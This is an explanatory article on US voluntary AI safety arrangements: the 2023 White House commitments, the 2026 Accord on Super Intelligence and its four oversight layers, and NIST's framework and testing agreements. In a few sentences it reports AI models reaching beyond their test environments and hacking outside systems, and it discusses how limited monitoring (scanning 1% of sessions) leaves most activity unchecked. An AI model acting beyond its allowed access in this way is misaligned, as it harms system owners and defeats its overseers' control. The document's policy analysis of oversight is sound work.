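# Voluntary AI safety standards agreed between the US government and technology companies

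## What an opt-in AI safety standard is and who takes part

Voluntary AI safety standards in the United States are rules, promises and testing arrangements that AI companies take on without a legal duty to do so. They mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the harm these models could do or help people do, such as breaking into computer systems or making biological and chemical weapons. With no general federal law on frontier models, two administrations, one from each party, have relied on these arrangements since 2023. Joe Biden's White House collected public pledges from AI companies in July and September 2023. Donald Trump's White House collected pledges on 29 September 2026 with a one-page text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Between those dates, a government institute wrote standards with industry, companies signed agreements to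 let officials test their models, and a presidential order of June 2026 invited companies to show the government new models early.

"Super Intelligence" in the Accord's title means artificial intelligence. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered officials to use the new term in place of the old one, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Since then, government pages have often used "SI" instead of "AI".

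### Standards, promises, agreements, licences and regulations

People call nearly all of these arrangements "standards", which hides how differently they bind a company.

In US government usage, a standard is a document, and its existence alone doesn't commit anyone to follow it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets federal policy on standards in Circular A-119, last revised in 2016. The circular defines a standard as rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and includes test methods, measurements and definitions of terms. It excludes codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct. An opt-in standard is one that a company may choose whether to adopt. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finding and handling the risks of AI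 systems. A company can follow all or part of it without telling anyone.

The Accord is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by companies about their own conduct. Six companies signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu's Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). It is probably not a standard by OMB's definition, because a one-page pledge of good behaviour is closer to a code of ethics than to a test method.

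A testing agreement is more definite because the company signs an agreement to let a government body examine its models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for evaluations before release. The government needs the company's consent because it cannot otherwise access an unreleased model on the company's own computers. It needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, such as the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which government testers have assessed.

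A company that needs a licence may not act until the government grants one, so if officials don't respond, the company must wait. The United States does not require a licence to release an AI model. The closest equivalent in the industry is the export licence that the Commerce Department began requiring in October 2022 for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

A regulation is a binding rule, with a legal penalty for breaking it, and it need not involve asking permission first. Cars show the difference well. The federal road safety agency sets national safety standards, but a carmaker certifies its own vehicles, sells them, and answers for it afterwards if they fall short. In AI, California passed a law in September 2025 to make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks, with civil penalties for breach. (Strictly that is a statute, while lawyers often keep "regulation"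 for rules that an agency makes under one. For a company's purposes the two bind alike.)

These categories overlap. ASTM International, a private body that has written technical standards since 1898, describes its standards as "strictly voluntary" and adds that government agencies often use them in regulation and purchasing. When an agency copies such a standard into a rule, companies that were free to ignore it must comply with the same text.

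The term "public-private partnership" is also used more loosely in AI safety than in road building or water supply, where it usually means a long contract under which a private firm finances, builds or runs a public asset. In AI safety, it means only that officials and companies work together, without shared ownership or a long-term service contract. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses "partnership" in this sense to report the release of DualChem, the data company Scale's test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry. The Auditor, a trade publication, uses the term even more loosely, presenting a statute about technical standards as a prime example.

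### Four senses of "voluntary"

Officials and companies describe all of the current federal arrangements as voluntary. That can mean at least four things:

1. No duty to join: no law obliges a company to take part.
2. Freedom to leave: a company that has joined can stop.
3. No penalty for breach: a company that stays in but breaks the terms faces no legal sanction.
4. No imposed cost for staying out: the government does not make life worse for companies that decline.

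A scheme can have any of these without the others. Nobody has to sign an ordinary commercial contract, but a party that breaks one can be sued. Breaking a public pledge usually carries no penalty of its own, although the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can sue a company that misleads its customers with a false promise. Outsiders often cannot tell how free a company is to leave. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, so the public could not read the terms on which a company might withdraw.

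Most of the dispute over whether these standards are really voluntary is about what a company loses by staying out. Suppose the Commerce Department publishes a testing code for AI models. No law requires companies to sign it, signatories can leave on a month's notice, and the code contains no fines. A hypothetical company, Larkfield, decides not to join because it would cost $5 million a year in staff time and delayed releases. The department then announces that only signatories may bid for federal AI contracts, which earn Larkfield $200 million a year, and Larkfield signs the same week. Although no law required Larkfield to join, its finance director could truthfully say that the company had no real choice.

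This test is harder to apply than the example suggests, for two reasons. First, it counts only disadvantages that the government imposes. If private customers prefer suppliers who follow the code, Larkfield may feel just as much pressure, but that pressure comes from the market. Second, the test needs a baseline. Shutting a company out of contracts it could bid for last year plainly makes it worse off. Offering signatories something new, such as free security testing by government experts, leaves other companies where they were, though perhaps behind their competitors. A reasonable baseline is the position a non-signatory would be in if the scheme did not exist. People will still disagree about cases in the middle, which include many of the measures a government can use.

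### The agencies and the companies

NIST is an agency of the Commerce Department that does research, develops tests and writes guidelines, but has no power to regulate. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page it updated the day after the Accord, describes its AI work in those terms and still lists the Risk Management Framework.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small office within NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and had its present name by October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The office makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological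 and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its listed tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it argues abroad for the same companies whose products it examines.

The US center for AI safety is very small for its job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The center had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

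The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June 2026 order, its director uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The offer of early government access applies only to these models. The NSA is therefore responsible for classified testing, while CAISI handles unclassified testing.

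The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of infrastructure such as power and water to defend theirs. It can issue binding directives only to federal agencies. The June order also gave it the job of helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence.

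Several White House offices sit above these agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology. In July 2025 it released the administration's AI Action Plan, which GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* summarised as a programme of private-sector leadership and the removal of "red tape". The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy. OMB oversees agencies' budgets and their use of standards. In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, "AI czar" to coordinate the rest. Clayton also leads a new Super Intelligence Force whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

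CAISI, the US AI testing agency, has become less separate from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that Kratsios and Cairncross had been co-managing CAISI for about six months at the Commerce Secretary's invitation, and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account of the new reporting line, which they described as informal. Some critics expect political pressure on CAISI's findings, while others think that being close to the president could bring the office more attention and money, and both could be right.

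Six companies signed the Accord. Five of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build frontier models. The sixth, Nvidia, matters mainly because it makes the chips on which the others train their models. Microsoft develops its own models and has a testing agreement, but it did not sign the Accord. Chinese developers such as Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, take part in none of these arrangements.

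### Why the government prefers standards written with industry

The preference is much older than AI. Federal agencies used to write many of their own technical specifications. OMB began to turn them away from this in the 1980s with the first versions of Circular A-119, and Congress made the policy law in the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1996). Under section 12(d), all federal agencies must use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policies. An agency may depart from this if compliance would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain why to OMB. The Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* describes this as a shift from developing standards inside government to being a customer for outside standards.

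OMB gives three reasons for the government to use standards developed by the private sector. First, the government saves the cost of writing its own standards and pays less for goods, since suppliers don't need to make a special version for one buyer. Second, companies gain an incentive to develop standards that serve national needs, which OMB expects to help growth, competition and trade. Third, most of the expertise is in the private sector. This is especially true of frontier AI, because a handful of companies know far more than anyone else about how their models work and fail.

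But OMB does not count just any text that companies have agreed on. A consensus process in its sense has five marks:

- openness to all interested parties
- balance, so that no single interest dominates
- due process, including notice, time to comment and a fair way to resolve conflicting views
- a route of appeal on procedure
- consensus, which means general agreement though not necessarily unanimity

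The best-known AI arrangements do not fit this description. NIST, which published the Risk Management Framework, is a government institute, not a private standards body. The Accord is a pact between a president and six companies and is far from open or balanced. The work that CAISI began in February 2026 on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, is a closer match. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists industry-led development of standards as the first of its three aims. OMB lets agencies use other suitable standards where no consensus standard exists, which will often be the case in a field this young. Still, defenders of a White House pledge cannot fairly cite the American tradition of consensus standards, because the pledge did not go through that process.

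The tradition also doesn't settle whether AI safety rules should be mandatory. The 1995 act binds agencies, not companies, and OMB applies the policy to regulation as well as purchasing. The policy governs whose standards an agency should use once it has decided to act. Congress could pass a law requiring safety tests for frontier models and leave the technical content to a consensus body, which would be fully consistent with Circular A-119.

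### Why a president cannot license AI models alone

An executive order is an instruction from the president that requires people within the executive branch to do or stop doing something, and it cites the authority for doing so, as Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) explains. Private companies are not part of the executive branch, so the government needs a law passed by Congress to forbid a company to release a model without permission and to punish it for doing so. Agencies hold only the powers that Congress has given them, and no statute gives any agency the power to license AI models in general.

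The leading precedent on the limits of presidential orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held that such an order needed a basis in a statute or in the Constitution, and that this one had neither. No president has tried to license AI models by decree, so it is an inference from cases like this one that the same limit would apply, though a fairly safe one. Trump's change of vocabulary met the same limit on a smaller scale. He could tell officials to write "Super Intelligence", but he had to call on Congress to put the term into law.

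The order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), stays well inside the limit. It directs officials to design a framework that developers may use, and names no particular statute as its basis. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause may reflect Trump's policy preferences as well as the limits of his legal authority. In the order's opening section he rejects "overly burdensome regulation", so he may well not have wanted a licensing system even if he could have had one.

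The limit applies to a *general* system, and presidents can do a good deal short of that under existing law. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Export control law covers chips, and purchasing law lets the government choose what it buys and on what terms. None of these powers amounts to a licence to release a model, but each gives officials something to grant or withhold when they invite a company to volunteer.

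## Public pledges made at the White House, 2023 and 2026

Biden and Trump used none of these powers to obtain the two White House pledges. In 2023, the companies listed practices they would follow, such as testing a model before release. In 2026, they mostly agreed on who should check that a company's practices work, and let each company choose its own practices.

### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

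The July text contains eight promises. Six of them concern safety, security and openness:

- Testing: the company's staff and outside experts would attack each major new model before release, a practice called red-teaming. They would look for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, for hacking ability, and for signs that a model could copy itself.
- Sharing information: companies would tell each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
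- Guarding the models: companies would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model, and would limit access to staff who needed it.
- Finding flaws: companies would reward outsiders who reported weaknesses in their systems.
- Labelling: companies would develop watermarks or other marks of origin for sound and images made by AI. The promise did not cover text.
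- Public reporting: with each significant release, the company would publish the model's abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.

The other two promises were to study bias, loss of privacy and other harms to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The wording is looser than this list suggests. For example, the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information. The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so they applied to no model the public could use on the day of the announcement. The text named OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the models for comparison. It set no deadlines, and no official had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises.

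On 26 July, within a week of the pledges, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI acted on one of them by founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

### What became of them under Trump

Biden's October 2023 order on reporting test results made part of the companies' testing pledge legally binding until Trump revoked the order. Trump did not need to revoke the pledges themselves, because they were the companies' own promises.

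The July 2023 pledges are probably still in force by their own terms. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, and Congress has passed no such law. A company might argue that California's law of September 2025 covers some of the same issues and releases it from that part of the pledges, but the 2023 text is unclear on whether a state law counts.

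After the administration that had collected the pledges left office, the new White House replaced the previous website, so the text is now in an archived copy. In March 2025 Anthropic removed its references to the commitments from a page on its website. After the news site TechCrunch reported this, the company said it still stood by them, though no official was asking for proof. Researchers later scored the companies on the 2023 pledges and found very uneven results.

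### The Accord's name, signatures and absentees

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, then took them out to the driveway to meet reporters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the voluntary accord on AI standards there before its release. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he said the leaders had drafted the list of principles. Trump posted the document on Truth Social, his social media site, late that day.

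News reports gave the document two names. Basu, in Axios, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Indian news agency ANI, in a report webindia123 published as *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as did Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Both names refer to the same document, because the reports describe the same signatures and the same four layers of checks. The first name has lasted better. The accounting firm EY used it in November in guidance for company boards, Duggan (2026), *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. The document has one page of text and one of signatures, so some reports call it a one-page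 pact and others a two-page one.

Trump and one executive from each of six companies signed the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Brockman is OpenAI's president; its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote speech at the company's developer conference that day. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) names SpaceX where other reports name xAI. Both names refer to Musk's single signature, since xAI is now part of SpaceX.

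Microsoft and Amazon are the most important American developers that did not sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was among the executives who met Trump that day, according to a second version of the Associated Press story (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Read the deal*, 2026). Two weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out the company's proposals and called for "real and effective" safety standards (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

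Fifteen companies made the voluntary commitments in 2023, but only five of them signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. xAI, which wasn't among the fifteen, also signed. The absence of Amazon and Microsoft matters more than that of a firm like Adobe, because they build large models and rent computing power to other developers, while Adobe isn't trying to build the most capable general model.

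### What the four layers require

The Accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models" but does not define a frontier model. Nvidia's position is odd because the Accord contains no promise about chips.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developers intend. The monitoring should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Including training is an advance on the 2023 pledge, which tied testing to public releases, because a model can do damage before its release. Mascellino connected this layer to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models that reached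 beyond their test environments.

The Accord does not require companies to run any particular test. It also sets no level of capability at which a company must act, so two signatories could find the same hacking ability in their models and respond differently. It names fewer dangers than the 2023 pledges, which also included radiological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

This layer also contains the Accord's most definite promise, that companies will "ensure" their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Under a literal reading, a single break-in by a signatory's model would breach it. The wording leaves open whether "unintended" means unintended by the developer or by the user. The first reading would require a company to stop every criminal who might use its model to break into a system, which no company can guarantee. The second is narrower, covering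 only break-ins that a model carries out on its own, and fits the incidents that led up to the meeting.

Under the second layer, each company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The Accord doesn't specify what powers the team should have, whom it should report to, or whether its members may also work on the models they check. A team that can only write memos to executives would satisfy the wording. These details matter because staff can spot a danger and still be overruled. On the day of the signing, as Basu noted, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

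The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor usually examines a company's procedures and records, while an evaluator tests the model itself, and a company may choose either. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out that the Accord names no auditors. The Accord also doesn't specify who qualifies, so an accounting firm, a university laboratory or a two-person start-up could do the job. The company would choose the auditor and presumably pay it. The Accord doesn't guarantee the auditor access to unreleased models, internal logs or staff. Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection. Duball quoted him telling reporters that it was "very hard" for someone to get into these models because they were so complex.

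The biggest weakness of this layer is that the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company uses a program to scan 1% of its model's work sessions for signs of hacking. An auditor who confirms that the program has scanned 1% of sessions every day can accurately report that the control operates as intended, even though nobody is watching the other 99%. An auditor applying an outside standard would assess whether 1% is enough.

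The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. Boards can replace chief executives, so in principle this layer has the most power, but how much varies by company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace even formally independent directors. For xAI, the relevant board is presumably that of SpaceX, which is mainly a rocket and satellite company. Zuckerberg told reporters that "all of our boards of directors" would review the auditors' reports, which is a looser arrangement than a dedicated committee.

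No layer expressly gives anyone the power to stop a release or a training run. The fourth arguably does so by implication, because a committee that cannot delay a release cannot ensure much. But a chief executive could equally read it as a duty to follow up after a release. The drafters could have settled this in one sentence. OpenAI settled it for itself in September 2024, when it announced that a board safety committee could delay a model's release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns.

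The Accord also sets no deadline for putting the layers in place and does not require companies to publish anything. A company could commission an audit, receive a damning report, pass it to the board committee and say nothing publicly without violating the Accord.

### How companies check their accounts

The four layers closely resemble the checks that large American companies run on their finances. Staff who handle money follow controls, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Internal auditors test those controls, an outside accounting firm examines the accounts, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Much of this was common practice before Congress tightened the rules with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, and the law now settles many points that the Accord leaves to the companies.

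| Layer in the Accord | Counterpart in a company listed on a US stock exchange | What binding rules settle there |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Controls over payments, records and reporting | Management must assess the controls every year, and the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts |
| Internal team | Internal audit department | The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have one |
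| External auditor or evaluator | Outside accounting firm | The firm must register with an oversight board that inspects its work, and may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee | Every member must be independent of management, and the committee itself hires, pays and oversees the auditor |

Congress passed the act after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron nominally had all four layers. But its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also taken over much of its internal audit work. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, which gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy. Nothing in the Accord rules out a similar arrangement between an AI company and the firm that checks it, unless one reads a lot into the word "independent".

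Another large difference is publication. A listed company must disclose serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion on those controls, so investors can react. In the first year of the audit requirement, auditors found the controls ineffective at about one company in six, including many that had reported no trouble before. Under the Accord, the public might never learn of an equivalent finding.

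Even an exact copy of the financial rules would work less well for AI. Accountants have detailed published rules for what counts as revenue or debt, and they mostly examine past events. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of alignment and must judge what a model might do in untested situations. This is a reason to expect less certainty from the third layer, but hardly a reason to leave out the parts that don't depend on the science, such as who hires the auditor and who sees the report.

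### Meetings, future law and "morally binding"

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They set no timetable. The Accord doesn't require them to admit officials, smaller developers or independent researchers, so whatever they produce won't automatically meet OMB's definition of a consensus standard. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, and a president's signature on a pledge doesn't exempt them. Shared tests are therefore a legally safer outcome of the meetings than the joint slowdown that some of the executives had been calling for.

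The Accord's key sentence on legislation is "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." (The first version of the Associated Press story has "and" instead of "or", but ANI, Axios and Infosecurity Magazine all have "or".) ANI's report presented this as formal acknowledgement that the measures could become federal statutes. That is broadly fair, but "may make sense" doesn't commit anyone to support a bill, and the sentence doesn't mention federal law in particular. The companies add that they will carry out the steps whether or not a law requires it. In this respect the Accord is firmer than the 2023 commitments, which the companies meant to keep only until regulation replaced them.

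The president showed no sign of wanting a law soon. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he had promised earlier that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The signatories were more open to further steps. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". By contrast, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, praised the Accord, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

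The phrase "morally binding" comes from Trump's remarks to reporters and isn't in the text that ANI reproduced. House Speaker Mike Johnson, standing with him, described the commitments as "voluntary on behalf of the industry". The News International reported that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. A company can presumably withdraw at any time, since there is no procedure for leaving. Trump signed as president, but all four layers set out duties only for the companies.

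Trump told reporters that the companies would comply because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", and he expected them to police each other. The first reason is partly convincing, since a serious accident could drive away a company's customers, expose it to lawsuits and end its chance of selling shares to the public. But those pressures existed before the signing and had not prevented the incidents that led to it. The Accord also contains no mechanism for the companies to police each other. No signatory has a right to see another's models, controls or audit reports, so a company might learn of a rival's lapse only from the news.

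Other laws still apply to a false public promise. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could go after misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive promises. Investors can also sue publicly traded companies over false statements that affect the share price. FTC cases and investor suits are strongest against a specific claim, such as "an outside firm audited this model in May", because a court can test very little if a company repeats only the Accord's general wording.

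### What had followed by December 2026

The clearest result was Jay Clayton's appointment as AI czar on 4 October, after Trump had said that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Clayton had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules on company accounts and their auditors, so he knows the financial version of the four layers well. But the job as Trump described it is broader and vaguer than enforcing the Accord. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is to "coordinate the Federal Government's engagement" with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Coordinating with companies is different from inspecting them, and the title of czar carries no legal powers of its own.

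The planned ten-person board was less definite from the start. Rugaber and colleagues reported Trump's suggestion that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Reuters, in a story published by The Straits Times as *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), reported that he was only considering such a board, and he named no members. The Super Intelligence Force may have taken over the idea. If so, the idea changed, because the group includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary and so is not a body of outsiders.

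Progress inside the companies is harder to follow because the Accord doesn't require them to announce a meeting, an auditor or a new board committee. A company's silence therefore doesn't show whether it has done the work. Accounting firms saw a market for their services. EY sells audits and risk advice to boards, and the November guidance by Duggan, a partner in its risk consulting business, addressed how boards could oversee AI more actively. Better evidence should come in spring 2027, when Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, send shareholders their annual proxy statements, which describe each board's committees. OpenAI is a private company and doesn't have to issue one.

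In December, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft also agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for AI development, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drew up with government and academic figures around a summit with King Charles III, according to The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026).

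## NIST's voluntary standards and its testing agreements with companies

Auditors who check AI companies under the Accord need a standard to check them against, but the Accord doesn't provide one. The obvious source is NIST, which has published voluntary guidance on AI risk since 2023. Since August 2024, its AI office has also tested companies' models under signed agreements.

### How NIST writes a standard

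NIST cannot order companies to follow its guidance, so it tries to write guidance they will want to use and involves them early. It usually starts with a request for information, a public notice with questions that anyone may answer. Staff then hold workshops, publish a draft, take written comments for a month or more, and revise, sometimes through several drafts.

In a January 2021 law, Congress ordered NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST sent out questions that July, published a concept paper in December and full drafts in March and August 2022, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. While developing the framework, it held three workshops and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

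NIST's staff decide what goes into the final text without a vote by commenters, and a company that loses an argument has no formal appeal, so the process doesn't meet OMB's definition of consensus. It is still fairly open. A small charity can comment on the same draft as Google, though Google can more easily spare people to attend every workshop.

The main drawback is the time this takes. Eighteen months passed between the first questions and the final text, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before that text was finished. NIST then took until July 2024 to publish a companion document on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Comment periods alone can last three months. NIST allowed 60 days for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft it published in August. On 24 November it asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices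 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more someone can do on a task, such as making a weapon, with a model's help than without it. Comments on that draft close on 22 February 2027, and by then some companies may well have replaced the models they were selling when it came out.

Some of NIST's work on AI incidents has moved faster than the rest. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, and the agency published a report on its findings in November (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The report lists future work, including an update to NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyberattacks, but isn't yet guidance itself. By then, NIST had already joined two other agencies in publishing voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, in mid-October.

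### The AI Risk Management Framework

The framework deals with risks to "individuals, organizations, and society", in the words of NIST (2026), and is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer. It has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 more specific outcomes:

- Govern: decide who answers for AI risks, write policies and train staff. This function runs through the other three.
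- Map: work out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test for those risks and track them, with numbers where possible.
- Manage: decide which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, and prepare for failures.

Suppose Penhallow, an online furniture shop, wants an AI agent to handle customer service. The agent can look up orders, answer questions and pay refunds of up to $300.

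Under "govern", Penhallow makes its head of customer service responsible for the agent and lets her switch it off without asking anyone. The company also agrees with the model's supplier on how quickly each will report faults to the other.

Under "map", staff write down what could go wrong. The agent might pay refunds to people who aren't owed them, show one customer another's address, or invent a returns policy. Air Canada's website chatbot made an error similar to the last of these when it gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate him.

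Under "measure", staff run the agent on 2,000 past refund requests with known right answers. It wrongly pays 30 of them, or 1.5%, at an average of $80. Penhallow gets 100,000 refund requests a year, so it can expect about 1,500 wrong refunds, costing $120,000. In a second test, staff pose as other customers in 500 conversations, and the agent gives away an address in five of them.

Under "manage", Penhallow decides what to do about these results. The agent would save $400,000 a year in wages, so the shop can afford some wrong refunds, but it lowers the refund limit to $100 and sends larger requests to a person. It won't accept the leaks, so it removes the agent's access to addresses, even though customers will now have to speak to a person to change a delivery. It repeats the test before launch, and after launch staff check a sample of conversations every week.

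Penhallow had to decide for itself that a 1.5% error rate was tolerable for refunds and that 1% was too high for addresses, because NIST deliberately left the tolerable level of risk to each organisation. A rival with the same results could accept both risks and truthfully say that it had followed the framework. That is reasonable for refunds, because the shop bears the loss. Under the framework, a frontier developer also decides how much help with biological weapons its model may give, which is much harder to defend because most of the people at risk are not its customers and have no say.

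NIST doesn't certify that anyone follows the framework. A company can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, but the auditor certifies the company's management system, not the safety of a particular model.

There is also little evidence on how much difference such standards make. In 2026, three years after the framework came out, NIST published a report that only sketches a possible way to evaluate whether an AI standard meets its goals, such as reducing harm and promoting innovation.

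The framework nevertheless has influence beyond the companies that choose to use it. Some state laws refer to it, and NIST adapts it to particular fields through supplements called profiles. NIST lists an early outline of one for critical infrastructure. Politics can also affect the framework's content. The White House told NIST in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

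### From safety institute to standards center

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to help with its guidance and tests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. A week earlier he had said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", although the institute had never had the power to regulate. ETCentric quoted that remark in *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

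The mission changed more than the regulation did. CAISI now concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattack. It also assesses foreign models for hidden backdoors and tracks how American AI compares with its rivals. The Department of Commerce said CAISI would also work with BIS, the bureau that runs export controls. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the office: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them includes the word "safety". CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities, as the institute did before the change of name, and by 2026 it had agreements with more developers than the old institute ever had.

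The consortium has moved in the same direction. NIST now describes the consortium's focus as AI innovation and adoption, and six task groups work on different parts of measurement and evaluation.

The newest work concerns AI agents. In February 2026, CAISI began an initiative with three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because agents act for people. If a customer's agent asks a courier's agent to redirect a delivery, the courier needs to know that the request really comes from the customer and that the agent has permission to make it. Identity is a good subject for a voluntary standard because no company can solve the problem alone. Each company also gains by using the same method as the others, so few have a reason to depart from it.

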